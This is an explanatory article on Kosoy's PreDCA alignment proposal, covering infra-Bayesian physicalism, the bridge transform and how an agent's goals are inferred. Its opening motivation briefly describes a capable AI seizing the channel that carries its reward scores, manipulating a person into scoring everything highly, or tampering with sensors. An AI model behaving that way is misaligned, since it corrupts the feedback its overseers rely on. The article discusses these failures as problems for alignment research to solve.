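# PreDCA: Identifying a Human User as a Computation and Inferring Their Values

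## What PreDCA proposes and the ideas it rests on

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed it in 2022. In PreDCA, a very capable AI would treat its user as a program the universe runs, infer from that program what the user values, and act on those values. Nobody has built such a system. PreDCA is an informal specification, and much of the mathematics it needs does not exist yet.

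PreDCA addresses the problem of how an AI could come to have a particular person's values as its goal. A common approach is to have a person reward the AI by scoring its behaviour, and to train it toward whatever scores well. But a sufficiently capable AI could also get high scores by seizing the channel that carries them, or by manipulating the person into scoring everything highly. A hand-written list of values has no such channel, but someone has to write it completely and without mistakes, which Kosoy thinks is harder than pointing the AI at a human who already has the values. Pointing is also difficult. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy imagines sensors that read a person's muscles and pass the signals to an AI. The AI might learn to refer to the sensors rather than the muscles, in which case there would again be a channel to tamper with.

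In PreDCA, the AI uses its own model of the world, rather than the channel, to identify the person and work out what they valued before the AI could influence them. Changing the person's mind later would gain the AI nothing, because it serves the values the person held earlier.

In PreDCA, the AI starts with many weighted hypotheses about the world. For each one, it uses an operation called the bridge transform to work out which computations the universe runs if that hypothesis is true. It then looks for agents among those computations, using a score for how well a program pursues a given goal. It recognises the user among these agents by the tight loop of cause and effect between the user and the AI early in the AI's existence. If it finds no user, or more than one, it drops the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes. Finally,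 it chooses a single policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that does best across all the remaining hypotheses, judged under each one by the utility function of that hypothesis's user.

PreDCA defines a target that a computer could not compute directly. Similarly, "play the move that wins against every defence" defines good chess but doesn't help a player find the move. Kosoy hopes that some practical algorithm will approximate the target without going through every hypothesis. There is a precedent in environments with a small number of states, where practical learning algorithms approach the results of an ideal Bayesian reasoner without doing that reasoner's calculations. Those environments are much simpler than a world with people in it, and Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the details of the algorithm were still unknown.

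### Versions and names

PreDCA builds on an earlier theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. IBP is a theory of agents whose beliefs and goals concern which computations the universe runs. Kosoy explained it at length to Daniel Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (April 2022). Its philosophical basis is computationalism, which Marcus Ogren summarizes in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) as the view that whether something exists depends only on whether the universe instantiates a particular computation anywhere.

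PreDCA followed in 2022, in a recorded talk and a note on an online forum. The blogger carado turned the talk into formulas, and Martín Soto then wrote an account for readers who did not know the mathematics. The 2022 version has three steps, which give PreDCA its name. First, the AI detects its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Next, it classifies them and rejects any hypothesis in which one of them looks malign. Finally, it assists the human precursors by acting on some aggregate of their utility functions.

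In 2023 Kosoy restated the proposal as Physicalist Superimitation. Superimitating an agent means pursuing the same goals as that agent, but more effectively. The basic 2023 version has a single user instead of a group of human precursors, and no separate step for classifying malign ones. In notes later added to the 2023 article, Kosoy renamed IBP Formal Computational Realism and the protocol Computational Superimitation, or COSI. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding page for the small research group she runs with Appel, still uses the name Physicalist Superimitation and lists it as one candidate among possible alignment protocols. This is consistent with the 2023 article, where she calls the case for a mathematical theory of agents much more robust than the case for this protocol.

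### Programs, policies and short descriptions

A program here is any fixed rule that turns an input into an output, whether it runs on a chip or in a brain. An agent is a program whose input is the history of everything it has done and observed so far and whose output is its next action. The agent's policy is the complete rule, which gives an action for every possible history. Most of these histories never happen, so many policies fit the record of a user's behaviour. PreDCA therefore looks for the user's program rather than relying on the record alone, because the program also determines what the user would have done in situations that never came up.

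A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A loss function is the same thing with the sign reversed, and Kosoy and Appel mostly write in terms of losses because the notation comes out cleaner. The harder choice is what counts as a way things could turn out. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the number depends on what the agent itself observes. People's values don't seem to work like that. Somebody can care how many people suffer from malaria without ever seeing a patient. There is a further difficulty for alignment in particular, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out: if each agent's utility function covers only its own observations, then a human with eyes and an AI with cameras have utility functions about different things, and one cannot even state that the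 two want the same outcome. IBP gives every agent a common subject matter, namely which computations the universe runs and what they output. Once utility functions have that form, it makes sense for one agent to adopt another's. (Whether human values fit the form is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

The description complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a million zeros has a very low K. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no much shorter program would reproduce it. Switching to a different programming language changes K by at most a constant that depends on the two languages. A simplicity prior formalizes Occam's razor by giving each hypothesis an agent considers a starting weight proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>. Each extra bit of description halves the weight,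 so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. PreDCA uses this prior when the AI weighs hypotheses about the world, and again when it infers the user's utility function, to keep out contrived answers such as "this person wants to do exactly what they did".

Kosoy's research programme starts from Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a model that combines a simplicity prior, Bayesian updating and expected utility maximisation. No computer can run AIXI, but it gives a clear picture of what an ideal agent might be. Kosoy objects to the form of its hypotheses.

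### Modelling the world from inside and from outside

An AIXI hypothesis is a program that predicts the agent's next observation from its past observations and actions. Kosoy calls this type of agent cartesian because the theory draws a fixed line between the agent and everything else. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not the pixels of a particular camera, so a cartesian agent has to add "bridge rules" to turn them into a hypothesis. These rules locate the agent's sensors in the universe and translate the state of the fields into pixel values. Kosoy told Filan that the translation is monstrous, though the equations themselves may be short and elegant.

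Her best illustration is a towel thrown over the camera, which turns every pixel black. A cartesian agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. From the agent's point of view, "all pixels black" is a very short description, so this hypothesis takes only a few more bits to describe than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because a dark camera is complicated to describe in terms of particles and has no special status in physics. The same bias toward the observer gives more weight to hypotheses in which somebody is simulating the AI's inputs, and some of those hypotheses could turn the AI against its user.

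Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that bridge rules can't take many bits to specify, so a good learner would soon pick them up. This has some force for a system that only makes predictions, since the number of serious mistakes grows roughly with the number of bits to learn. But an agent that has to act can learn much more slowly. Guessing an *n*-bit password, for example, takes on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts, even though the password adds only *n* bits to the description of the world. The example does not show that bridge rules are as hard to learn as passwords, and when Kosoy and Appel published the theory, they had not proved that their kind of agent learns any faster.

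A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, with no privileged place for the agent, so it has to find out where in that universe it is. It knows its own source code, so it searches for places where the universe runs that code, and it should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere in a hypothesis, the agent can more or less ignore that hypothesis.

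PreDCA needs this view from outside because the AI is supposed to infer the user's values from the period before the AI existed. A cartesian hypothesis leaves out everything that happened before the agent existed. A physicalist hypothesis treats the user and the AI as programs that the universe runs, and it includes the years before the AI was switched on as well as the years after.

### Belief as a set of distributions

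An agent that includes itself in its model of the universe can't hold a complete description of that universe, because the universe is bigger than the agent. A similar problem arises when two agents model each other. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Bayesian reasoning has good guarantees when the truth is among the reasoner's hypotheses, and much weaker ones otherwise.

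Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that sees one bit a day. It has a correct hypothesis about the bits on even days and no idea about the bits on odd days. A Bayesian agent must still assign the odd-day bits some probability, such as a 50% chance of being one. If only a third of them are actually ones, then none of the agent's hypotheses is right as a whole, and it may fail to converge on the truth about the even days too.

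An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd days open. Its belief is a set of probability distributions, in this case every distribution that follows the rule on even days, whatever it does on odd ones. The agent assigns no probabilities among the members of the set, and this sort of ignorance goes by the name of Knightian uncertainty. The set is convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. (IBP itself uses slightly more general sets, whose members may have a total weight below one.) To choose a policy π, the agent computes its expected utility under each distribution *P* in the set *C*, takes the lowest figure, and picks the policy for which that figure is highest:

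max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>*P*∈*C*</sub> E<sub>*P*,π</sub>[*U*]

Suppose the set contains every distribution that puts the chance that tomorrow's bit is 1 between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays 10 if the bit is 1 has a worst-case expected value of 3, and a ticket that pays 10 if the bit is 0 has a worst-case expected value of 4. The agent would therefore prefer a sure 3.5 to the first ticket, but not to the second. An agent that averaged evenly over the range would put the chance of a 1 at 0.45, value the tickets at 4.5 and 5.5, and prefer either ticket to the sure 3.5.

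As long as the truth lies somewhere in the set, the infra-Bayesian agent's expected utility cannot fall below the worst-case value. It is fair to ask whether an agent should focus so exclusively on the worst case, and the theory has no final answer. Kosoy conjectures that a set of axioms would single out the worst-case rule, and thinks this result, if true, would resolve much of the doubt.

### Why a program's output has to stay open

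IBP extends this kind of uncertainty to the results of computations. A hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about the physical world and about what programs output. A computational universe, written γ, assigns an output to every program. The set of all computational universes, Γ, includes wrong ones, such as those in which the program that adds 2 and 2 returns 5. Θ also relates the physical world to program outputs. For example, if a computer is about to display a program's result, then under Θ the number on the screen will match the program's output, whatever that output is.

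To decide whether the universe runs a program, the AI compares the physical world as it would be if the program returned 0 with the world as it would be if the program returned 1. If the two differ, something in the world is running the program. The comparison requires a hypothesis that allows both outputs, and ordinary probability does not allow them in the right way. In the simplest setting, supposing that the program returns 0 means keeping only the distributions in the set that assign zero probability to a return of 1. Some distributions remain if the set ranges from a certain 0 to a certain 1, but none remain if the belief is a single fifty-fifty distribution, so the AI has nothing to compare.

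Kosoy gave a smaller example when a reader asked whether the theory needed infra-Bayesianism. The answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" is always yes, she said, because the agent already knows the output and so has no alternative world to compare with the actual one. With ordinary probability distributions, the same problem affects nearly every program, so the theory counts almost all of them as running. PreDCA couldn't work then, because if every possible person is running, looking at which programs run doesn't narrow down who the user is.

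The same condition applies to the AI's own actions. The AI chooses by supposing that it follows different policies in turn, so it must not have already settled what it will do. Kosoy considers this safe to assume about an agent's own future actions, but not in general. That limitation matters for the 2022 version because if a hypothesis already fixes that a certain person created the AI, the AI cannot coherently suppose, within that hypothesis, that the person did otherwise.

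## How the AI works out which computations the universe runs

The AI judges whether the universe runs a program by comparing the physical world as it would be under two different outputs of that program. Kosoy explained to Filan that if the two worlds have nothing in common, the AI can be sure that the universe runs the program, and if they are exactly alike, it has no reason to think so. If the two worlds are probability distributions that partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines how probable it is that the program is running.

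The AI uses the same test to find itself. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers its own source code run with the red room as input. The output is an action, such as lifting the left hand or the right. If the physical world would differ depending on which action this computation outputs, then the universe runs the AI's code on that input, which is what it means for the hypothesis to predict a red room. A hypothesis can predict both a red room and a green one if the universe runs the code on both inputs. This test replaces the bridge rules of a cartesian agent.

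The test works only if the hypothesis relates programs to physical events. Filan asked how much of this relation the designers have to specify by hand, for instance by listing which physical arrangements count as computers. Kosoy answered that they specify none of it. The AI starts with a simplicity prior in which any relation between programs and physics is possible, and its experience narrows the possibilities.

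### The bridge transform

Suppose there are only two programs, each of which returns one bit. A computational universe γ is then a pair of bits, and the set Γ of all of them is {00, 01, 10, 11}. Some programs never finish, but γ assigns them an output anyway. Kosoy considers this harmless, because nobody will ever see evidence about the output of a program that never finishes.

The other ingredient is Φ, the set of possible physical worlds, each of which is a complete history rather than a snapshot. Φ can differ between hypotheses, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, and another in terms of quantum fields. A hypothesis Θ is a set of weightings over pairs (γ, *x*), where *x* is a physical world.

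What Θ lacks is any explicit statement of which programs are running. The bridge transform adds one, in the form of a set α of computational universes. These are the ones that the physical facts leave open. Kosoy described α to Filan as the facts about computations that physics "encodes, or knows, or whatever you like to call it". With two one-bit programs, α might be any of these:

| α | What the physical facts settle | Realised programs |
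|---|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing | Neither |
| {00, 01} | The first program returns 0 | The first |
| {00} | Both programs return 0 | Both |
| {00, 11} | The two outputs match | Neither on its own |

A lamp that lights when the two outputs match would, if lit, give the set {00, 11}. Kosoy and Appel call computations in this situation entangled, and because of such cases they treat α as the exact answer and a list of running programs as an approximation to it. (A real circuit would probably have to compute both bits before comparing them, in which case a more detailed description of the circuit would shrink α to a single pair.)

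Their Definition 1.1 turns Θ into a belief about triples (γ, α, *x*). This belief, written Br(Θ), is again a set of weightings. A weighting θ belongs to it if and only if it meets two conditions:

- θ gives weight only to triples in which γ is a member of α.
- For every function *s* from Γ to Γ, pr<sub>Γ×Φ</sub> χ (*s* × id)<sub>∗</sub> θ is a member of Θ.

The membership condition requires that programs' actual outputs be among those the physical facts leave open.

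The condition on *s* tests whether α is too large. It replaces each γ in the weighting θ with some other computational universe *s*(γ), leaving α and the physical world unchanged. Then χ deletes the weight on any triple whose new γ falls outside α, and pr drops α. The original hypothesis Θ must already allow the result. If the physical facts leave open whether a program returned 0 or 1, swapping one output for the other without changing the physical world should give another acceptable description of the same world. If Θ rules out the swapped description, the physical facts did settle the output, and α was too large. The deletions can lower the total weight, which is why IBP uses weightings whose total can fall below one.

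*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves that the transform always exists and that forgetting α afterwards gives back the original Θ. So the AI adds information about running programs without changing its beliefs about anything else. The proof takes any weighting in Θ and attaches to each γ the smallest possible α, which is {γ}. A swap then either leaves γ unchanged or moves it outside α, where its weight disappears. The result is a lighter version of the original weighting, and Θ contains all such versions by definition. But α = {γ} means that the physical facts settle the output of every program, so the transform can never rule out that a program is running. This later creates a problem for what agents are able to want.

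### A lamp and one program

Suppose a program returns either 0 or 1. A lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 1. The AI has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

| | Lit | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Program returns 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program returns 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The program is unrealised when α is {0, 1}, because the physical facts then leave both outputs open. Suppose a member of the bridge transform puts weight *u* on "lit, with α = {0, 1}". Replacing every output with 0 moves all of *u* onto "returns 0, lit", where the hypothesis allows at most 0.9. Replacing every output with 1 moves it onto "returns 1, lit", where the hypothesis allows at most 0.2. Both limits must hold, so *u* is at most 0.2. The same reasoning limits the weight on "dark, with α = {0, 1}" to 0.1, so the total weight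 on the program being unrealised is at most 0.3.

In one weighting that reaches this limit, the program always returns 0. The weighting puts 0.2 on "lit" and 0.1 on "dark", both with α = {0, 1}, and the remaining 0.7 on "lit" with α = {0}. It passes the check for every possible swap.

Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6 gives the general rule for one program with two outputs. The upper probability that the program is unrealised is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

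*d* = ½ (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7

A more intuitive way to read these numbers is to imagine that 30% of the time the lamp ignores the program and lights with probability 2/3, and that the other 70% of the time it lights exactly when the program returns 0. The lamp is then lit with probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 if the program returns 0, and with probability 0.2 if it returns 1, as required. Any account of this kind needs the lamp to depend on the program at least 70% of the time, but the dependence could be greater, so 0.3 is only an upper probability. The AI can conclude that the program is realised with a probability of at least 0.7.

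The total variation distance does not measure the size of the physical difference. Suppose the lamp is replaced by a needle on a dial that points to 40.0 if the program returns 0 and to 40.1 if it returns 1. The distance is 1, so the program is certainly realised. The distance stays at 1 however close the two positions are, and drops to 0 only when they coincide. For finite sets, Kosoy and Appel proved that the transform is continuous, meaning that a small change in a hypothesis makes only a small change in the result. The needle example shows that this fails when physical quantities vary continuously, although Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker form of continuity to hold. An AI that was slightly wrong about physics might therefore be badly wrong about which programs were running, and in PreDCA the AI uses that information to find its user.

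### Several hypotheses, and reasons to trust the definition

The AI has many hypotheses, and it has to apply the transform to each one before combining them. Suppose that under one hypothesis a screen shows the program's output, and under another it shows the opposite. The program is realised under both. But if the AI first mixed the two hypotheses half and half, the screen would show 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the program returned, and the evidence that anything was running would wash out. Applying the transform separately avoids this. It is also the only simple way to proceed when each hypothesis has its own Φ, because a weighting over tennis balls can't be averaged directly with a weighting over quantum fields. After the transform the AI can discard the physical worlds and average what is left:

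Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ζ(*i*) pr Br(Θ<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here ζ(*i*) is the prior weight of hypothesis Θ<sub>*i*</sub>, and pr now means forgetting the physical world while keeping γ and α.

The idea that outputs can vary freely as long as the physical facts stay the same is intuitive, but Kosoy and Appel write that it was not their original motivation, and that most of the justification for this definition comes from the transform's mathematical properties. For example, making a hypothesis more precise never makes the conclusions about which programs are running less precise. Also, if the AI takes the facts in α as its new description of the physical world and applies the transform again, it learns nothing further. A good definition ought to have these properties, but other definitions may have them too.

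Quantum mechanics would be a harder test, because people already disagree about what exists according to the theory. Kosoy told Filan that she had a way to write it as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, and believed she could prove that the bridge transform then reproduces the theory's usual predictions. At the time, she had worked out the details only for some simple special cases.

### Goals that refer to computations

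The AI can have goals as well as beliefs about pairs (γ, α). A loss function in IBP assigns a number *L*(γ, α) to every pair in which γ belongs to α. The set α specifies which outputs the physical world determines, and γ supplies those outputs. In Kosoy's example of a selfish goal, an agent wants the universe to run its own source code with the input of taking a nice bath and eating really tasty food. A kinder agent might want the universe to run other people's programs on similar inputs, or to run a larger computation that represents a whole society and its interactions.

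Goals are hard to define over physical worlds because Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next. A goal about paperclips means nothing in a hypothesis about quantum fields until somebody adds a rule for finding paperclips among the fields, and that rule is another bridge rule, with the same faults as the ones for cameras. Kosoy and Appel point out that once a hypothesis includes a description of paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles when all the paperclips are red.

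Γ, however, is the same for every hypothesis, so the AI can adopt the user's goals without first translating them into its own physics, even if the user thinks in terms of tables and friends and the AI's best theory is about strings. Goals that refer to whoever holds them need some care. Unlike "Alice's happiness", "my own happiness" depends on the holder's source code, so Kosoy and Appel let *L* take the agent's program as a further input. To serve a user who cares about their own happiness, the AI has to keep the user's program as that input instead of substituting its own.

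A goal about physical objects has to become a goal about computations. To want diamonds, an agent needs some theory of physics that defines "diamond". It then wants the universe to run computations that simulate this theory with plenty of diamonds. The theory could be classical, with diamond defined by its hardness and chemistry, or quantum mechanical, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. These definitions might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice. They also leave open what to do if the theory involves chance. Human preferences seem to them to work in much the same way, with a "theory of people" implicit in our brains in place of a theory of physics.

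An agent with goals of this kind doesn't distinguish between a thing and an accurate simulation of it. Filan compared a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one with a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the loss function more or less doesn't distinguish between them. It also can't express a preference such as wanting chairs if the universe is classical and sofas if it is quantum. She acknowledged that one could find this objectionable, but could also find it liberating because it removes the question of whether we are "real" if the universe is a simulation.

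The theory does not count copies of a computation. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies of it. But if they are moved side by side and then replaced with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, it is very unclear when the two copies became one. Kosoy concludes that the number of copies is not a well-defined quantity. Her argument shows only that the boundary is vague, and there could still be clear cases on either side of it. Still, α has no place to record a number of copies. It either settles an output or leaves it open, so in IBP a second identical run of the same program on the same input makes no difference.

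### Linked programs

In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto (2022) objected that the method doesn't find out which computations are running. He imagined two programs, one that searches for a model of a mathematical theory, which is a structure that satisfies all its axioms, and one that searches for a contradiction in the same theory. A theory with a model contains no contradiction, so the two searches can't both succeed. To avoid complications with programs that never stop, we can give both a time limit and suppose the AI knows that one of them will succeed within it.

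Suppose that a computer is running the search for a model and that nothing is running the search for a contradiction. To test the second search, the AI supposes that its output were different. Given what the AI knows, the output of the first search would then be different too, and so would the computer's screen. The search for a contradiction therefore passes the test even though no machine is running it.

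The notation gives the same result. Each output pair is written as two digits, the first for the search for a model, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The AI's hypothesis allows only 10 and 01. If the screen shows that the search for a model succeeded, then α is {10}, which settles both outputs. For the first program to be realised without the second, α would have to be {10, 11}, but the hypothesis excludes 11. More generally, one of Kosoy and Appel's theorems implies that if a hypothesis makes one program's output a function of the others' outputs, the AI can leave that program out, apply the transform, and fill in its output afterwards without changing the result.

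Soto thought the AI couldn't just ignore such links, because an AI that did so wouldn't know basic mathematics and couldn't form a correct model of the world. He also thought the problem followed too naturally from the framework for a patch to fix it. A real solution, he thought, would probably change the theory substantially, though he called this last point very speculative.

In reply, Kosoy accepted that if P is an uploaded human (a person's mind running as software) and the AI knows that a different program Q is functionally equivalent to P, then Q also counts as an uploaded human. This is reasonable from a computationalist point of view, because the two programs give the same output for every input, and it would be odd if only one of them were a person.

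Soto then gave an example where this looks much worse. P searches for a model of a theory, as before. Q simulates a room containing a person and a computer. The computer looks for a contradiction in the theory and gives the person an electric shock if it finds one, and Q outputs whether the person screamed. If the person screams if and only if they are shocked, Q's output is always the opposite of P's. Anyone who runs P then seems to have brought a person into existence, and possibly tortured them, just by searching for a model. Soto expected Kosoy to answer that Q carries more information than P, and he asked how to distinguish extracting information that a program already contains from rearranging the program to produce new information.

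Kosoy answered that if a person is really in the room, the universe must realise all the person's outputs throughout the process, as well as the computation that returns the scream. A computer running P determines only one bit. α therefore leaves open what the person says while waiting and everything else they do, so the bridge transform does not conclude that the universe is running the person. The line Soto asked for depends on what the physical facts determine, and rearranging a program can't add to that. Soto accepted this answer.

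I think the answer works against his example, but it has a condition.

The hypothesis must not contain everything the person would do in each case. If it contained one complete transcript for the person who gets a shock and another for the person who doesn't, a single bit would be enough to choose between them, and the person would count as running after all. A hypothesis that detailed seems very unlikely for a human being, but Definition 1.1 doesn't exclude it.

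The reply also doesn't change the result for the original pair of searches, where the search for a contradiction counts as realised even when only the search for a model is running. Soto reports that Kosoy had already said in conversation that the method finds the computations whose outputs the universe has information about, which are not quite the same as the ones that run. "Realised" therefore covers more than programs that are running in the ordinary sense. For example, if a friend uses a shortcut to work out exactly how you would answer a yes-or-no question, the universe has realised that answer without running you.

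The difference matters less for PreDCA than it might seem, because the AI is looking for a user's whole pattern of behaviour, and one answer is far too little to count as a user. A forecast that settles much of what a person would do, exactly and in detail, is a harder case, because IBP has no separate test for whether it is only information about the person or is the person running in another form.

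## How a program is recognised as an agent and its utility function inferred

The universe runs an enormous number of computations, including those in thermostats and shop tills, and very few of them are people. To find its user, the AI needs to tell how strongly a program pursues a goal and which goal that is. Kosoy and Appel's theory includes a score for how strongly a program pursues a given goal, and PreDCA uses this score to choose among goals.

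### Scoring a program against a goal

Take a program G and a utility function *U*. The AI works out how good the world would be, according to *U*, if G followed its actual policy, written G*. It compares this with the results of policies π drawn at random from some distribution ξ. The intelligence score is

g(G | *U*) = −log<sub>2</sub> Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[*U*(G, π) ≥ *U*(G, G*)]

The probability on the right is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own. (carado describes it as the chance that the random policy does worse, but the formula beside that explanation is correct.) Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.6 uses losses, so their inequality points the other way. They don't specify the base of the logarithm, but base 2 gives g in bits, the same unit as description complexity. In base 2, g is 3 if one policy in eight does at least as well as the agent's, and 10 if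 one in 1,024 does.

To calculate *U*(G, π), the AI applies the bridge transform to each of its hypotheses, keeps only the possibilities in which G's code outputs what π prescribes, and takes the worst-case expected utility over what is left. Some of G's outputs don't count, because somebody might run G's code on false memories. An agent held responsible for what it did in that case could never learn anything, since learning depends on trusting one's memory. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold an agent responsible for its action after a given history only if the universe also ran its code at every earlier step of that history, with the actions that the history records. They call this definition tentative because they have only one result supporting it so far.

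The score compares an agent with random policies because IBP has no perfect agent to serve as a standard. An agent needs source code that the universe can run, so the theory does not define g for an agent that no program can implement. However, Kosoy and Appel expect agents with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist. Such an agent would read its own source code and search by brute force for a policy within a tiny margin of the best.

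Kosoy and Appel's measure of how goal-directed something is depends on how hard it would be to do as well by chance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead proposes measuring how well one can predict a decision by assuming that it optimises a given utility function.

### From scores to goals

The AI doesn't know the user's goal in advance, so it considers every utility function and gives each one a probability:

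Pr[*U*] ∝ 2<sup>−K(*U*)</sup> / Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[*U*(G, π) ≥ *U*(G, G*)]

The numerator is larger for simpler goals, and the denominator is smaller for goals that the program achieves unusually well. Dividing by the denominator is the same as multiplying by 2<sup>g</sup>, so the right-hand side equals 2<sup>g(G | *U*) − K(*U*)</sup>. The most probable goal is therefore the one with the largest g − K(*U*), and that difference also measures how much of an agent the program is.

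Suppose an agent walks through ten rooms. Each room has two doors, with a coin behind one of them, and the coins follow no pattern. The agent sees nothing useful on the way, so its policy is just a list of ten yes-or-no choices, and there are 1,024 possible lists. Let ξ make them all equally likely. The agent picks the door with the coin every time. Here are four goals it might have, with invented but reasonable description lengths:

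| Goal | K(*U*) | Policies that do at least as well | g | g − K(*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect coins | 4 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Go through exactly these ten doors | 10 or more | 1 | 10 | 0 or less |
| Nothing matters | 1 | 1,024 | 0 | −1 |
| Avoid coins | 5 | 1,024 | 0 | −5 |

"Collect coins" is at least 64 times as probable as "go through exactly these ten doors", even though the agent achieves both perfectly. The first goal can be short because it doesn't have to list the coins' positions, which are part of the AI's hypothesis about the world.

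The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it misses one coin, 11 policies do at least as well at collecting coins (the perfect one and the ten that miss one coin), so g falls to about 6.5 and the difference to about 2.5. If it misses two, 56 policies do at least as well and the difference falls to about 0.2.

But mistakes make the goal less certain. Suppose the agent missed the coin in room seven. It may have wanted every coin except that one. This goal has a g of 10, but it takes about 3.3 extra bits to specify which room is the exception, and a little more to say that there is an exception at all. If that takes one bit, the difference is about 1.7, against 2.5 for "collect coins". The AI would narrowly favour "collect coins" and conclude that the agent made a mistake. In her 2022 note, Kosoy suspected that the utility function would be somewhat ambiguous for any imperfect agent, and thought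 the ambiguity could probably be resolved arbitrarily, or perhaps by some cautious rule.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent collects the first five coins and misses the last five. For "collect coins", 638 policies do at least as well, so g is only about 0.7. "Collect the first five coins and avoid the last five" has a g of 10, so it scores much higher even though it might take seven bits to describe. But the agent may have wanted all ten coins and missed the last five because the second half of its map was printed in mirror image.

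### Why it matters how random policies are drawn

A reader of carado's post asked which distribution the random policies are drawn from. The reader pointed out that if every sequence of actions is equally likely, and a person makes more choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the AI seems to conclude that the person's goal is to act exactly as a copy of that brain would.

Under this distribution, the contrived goal "act exactly like this program" does score higher than a simple goal that the program pursues imperfectly. Suppose a program 1,000 bits long makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices and gets nine out of ten right according to a goal that takes 20 bits to describe. Only the program's own policy fully achieves the contrived goal, so g is 10,000 for that goal, and subtracting about 1,000 bits for its description leaves 9,000. For the simple goal, about 2<sup>4,684</sup>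 of the 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible sequences do at least as well as the program, so g is about 5,300, and subtracting 20 bits barely changes it. The contrived goal therefore scores about 3,700 bits higher. The gap grows by almost half a bit with each further choice, while the program's length stays the same. This is a problem for identifying people's goals, because people make mistakes. For an agent that never made mistakes, both goals would have the same g, and the simple one would score higher because its description is shorter.

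Under this distribution, almost any simple system also counts as an agent. A program that answers yes 10,000 times in a row scores nearly 10,000 for the goal of always answering yes, so a device stuck on one output would count as a very capable agent.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ instead, and with that choice both problems go away. A simplicity prior gives the agent's own policy a probability of at least 2<sup>−K(G*) − *c*</sup>, where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. The agent's policy always does at least as well as itself, so

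Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[*U*(G, π) ≥ *U*(G, G*)] ≥ ξ(G*) ≥ 2<sup>−K(G*) − *c*</sup>

and therefore g(G | *U*) ≤ K(G*) + *c*.

So the 1,000-bit program has a g of at most about 1,000 for any goal, however many choices it makes. The goal of acting exactly like the program takes about as many bits to describe as the program's policy, because the goal specifies the policy, so its g − K(*U*) is about zero or less. For the simple goal, if a policy drawn from ξ has probability 2<sup>−600</sup> of getting nine choices in ten right, then g is 600 and the difference is 580. The stuck doorbell has a very short policy, so it can no longer score highly for any goal.

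### The 2023 measure

The agent with the misprinted map acted sensibly given what it believed. An AI that judges its choices by the correct map will get its goal wrong. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy therefore proposed a measure that looks for the agent's beliefs and its goal together. She calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = sup<sub>*U*,*M*</sub> [ min { K(π′) : E<sub>ζ<sub>*M*</sub>,π′</sub>[*U*] ≥ E<sub>ζ<sub>*M*</sub>,π</sub>[*U*] } − K(*U*, *M*) ]

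*M* is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, and the agent's initial beliefs ζ<sub>*M*</sub> are the simplicity prior for that language. For each pair of a goal and a language, the formula takes the length of the shortest policy whose expected utility is at least as high as π's, then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the language together. The score is the highest value over all pairs (strictly, the supremum, since there may be no highest one). A policy gets a high score if, for some simple combination of goal and beliefs, no simple policy would do as well.

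This score already includes the penalty for a complex goal, so it corresponds to g − K(*U*) in the earlier version. It is defined for cartesian agents, whose utility functions depend only on their own actions and observations. Kosoy thinks this simpler setting is a reasonable place to start.

She lists four properties that are easy to check:

- AIXI's policy has an infinite score.
- A computable policy scores at most its own description length, up to a constant. This is because π does as well as itself, so the minimum can't exceed K(π).
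- There are computable policies with scores as high as one likes, and with description lengths close to their scores.
- Changing the language in which the formula measures description length changes the score by at most a constant.

Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. On this interpretation, the score can't exceed the length of the description. This limit is an improvement on an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simple environments more weight. Their measure has no similar limit, and it requires the agent's goal to be given as a reward signal.

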